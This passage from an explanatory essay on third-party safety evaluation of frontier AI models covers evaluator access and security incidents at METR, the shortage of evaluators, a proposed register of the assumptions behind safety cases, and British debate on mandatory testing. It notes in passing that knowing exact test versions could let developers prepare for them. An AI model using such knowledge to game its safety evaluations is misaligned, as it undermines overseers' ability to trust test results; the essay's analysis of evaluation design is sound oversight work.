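These arrangements may do less for inability claims than the publicity suggests. OpenAI's four evaluators are examining alignment and safeguards, not what its models are unable to do. Their assignments also mostly differ, which covers more ground but provides few second opinions on any one question. METR works inside both companies, so the developers now share an evaluator more deeply than before.

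Each additional evaluator also increases the risk that secrets will leak. METR has reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with employee-like access would be a more valuable target. Charnock and colleagues propose reducing this risk with accounts that expire automatically, secure reading rooms and software that lets evaluators study a model without receiving a copy. These measures are common in other industries but don't eliminate the risk, so it makes sense to give only a few evaluators the deepest access and let others test through an API.

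The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR, by comparison, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Funding can pay for training new evaluators, but if they all learn from the existing ones, they will learn the same blind spots. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Such ties don't show that an evaluator is wrong, but they are a reason to recruit from elsewhere as well. Security firms that test banks' systems by breaking into them, for example, may think of attacks that AI researchers would not.

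### A register of shared assumptions

Even good evaluators will sometimes make the same mistake. Developers could limit the damage by listing in each safety case what the claim depends on: the evaluators, the version of each test, the software, the limits on tokens and attempts, any AI grader, and the main assumptions about attackers. Every developer would use the same name for the same item, so that when someone showed that an item was flawed, every claim that depended on it would automatically come up for review.

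A developer with no other evidence would then have to run new tests, add safeguards or withdraw the claim. This way, nobody would have to remember who had used what.

If the register had existed by late July 2026, once Anthropic had reported the error at Irregular, anyone with access could have looked up every claim that relied on Irregular's hacking exercises. Outsiders still have no way to do this. The register would not have prevented the error itself, because it would not have sealed the test environment.

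The inventory in Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol is the closest existing model for a register. They want it to record what was actually running during a test, because software can load settings other than those its name suggests. They admit that no list of software will include a misunderstanding shared by the test's writers and the system's builders. A register has the same limit, because it can contain only the assumptions that somebody noticed. Before 2008, the rating agencies might not have thought to write down their assumption that house prices wouldn't fall everywhere at once.

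A register of the experts and test versions used in each evaluation would cost little compared with a second evaluation, since developers already know most of what would go in it. Confidentiality is the bigger problem. A public list of biosecurity experts could put them at risk, and a list of exact test versions could help a developer prepare for those tests. Code names would solve much of this, with a regulator or another trusted body keeping the record of what each one refers to.

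### Making tests compulsory

Most of these proposals depend on developers' cooperation, so some governments have considered requiring it. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules in its 2024 election manifesto for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government postponed the bill in 2025. British newspapers reported that ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making the country less attractive to AI companies.

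The events of autumn 2026 strengthened both sides of this argument. AISI twice missed the chance to test new models before release, which a legal duty might have prevented. But in the second case the White House had asked the companies to wait, so a British law would have forced them to choose between two governments unless they delayed their British releases. A delay would have left AISI with nothing to test, and attackers elsewhere could still have used the models against British targets.

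AISI also depends on companies' goodwill for some of its best evidence, such as tests of models with their safeguards switched off. A company that resents a legal duty to give access might provide only the minimum, unless the law specifies in detail what access it must give.

Mandatory evaluation would stop developers from avoiding a strict evaluator, but it could make evaluations more alike than they are now. If the law required every developer to pass AISI's tests, they would all prepare for those tests and overlook whatever AISI had overlooked. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people, and a single official pass mark could have that effect. A better law would guarantee AISI access to models without prescribing its methods, and would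 require a second evaluation by an evaluator that neither AISI nor the developer chose.
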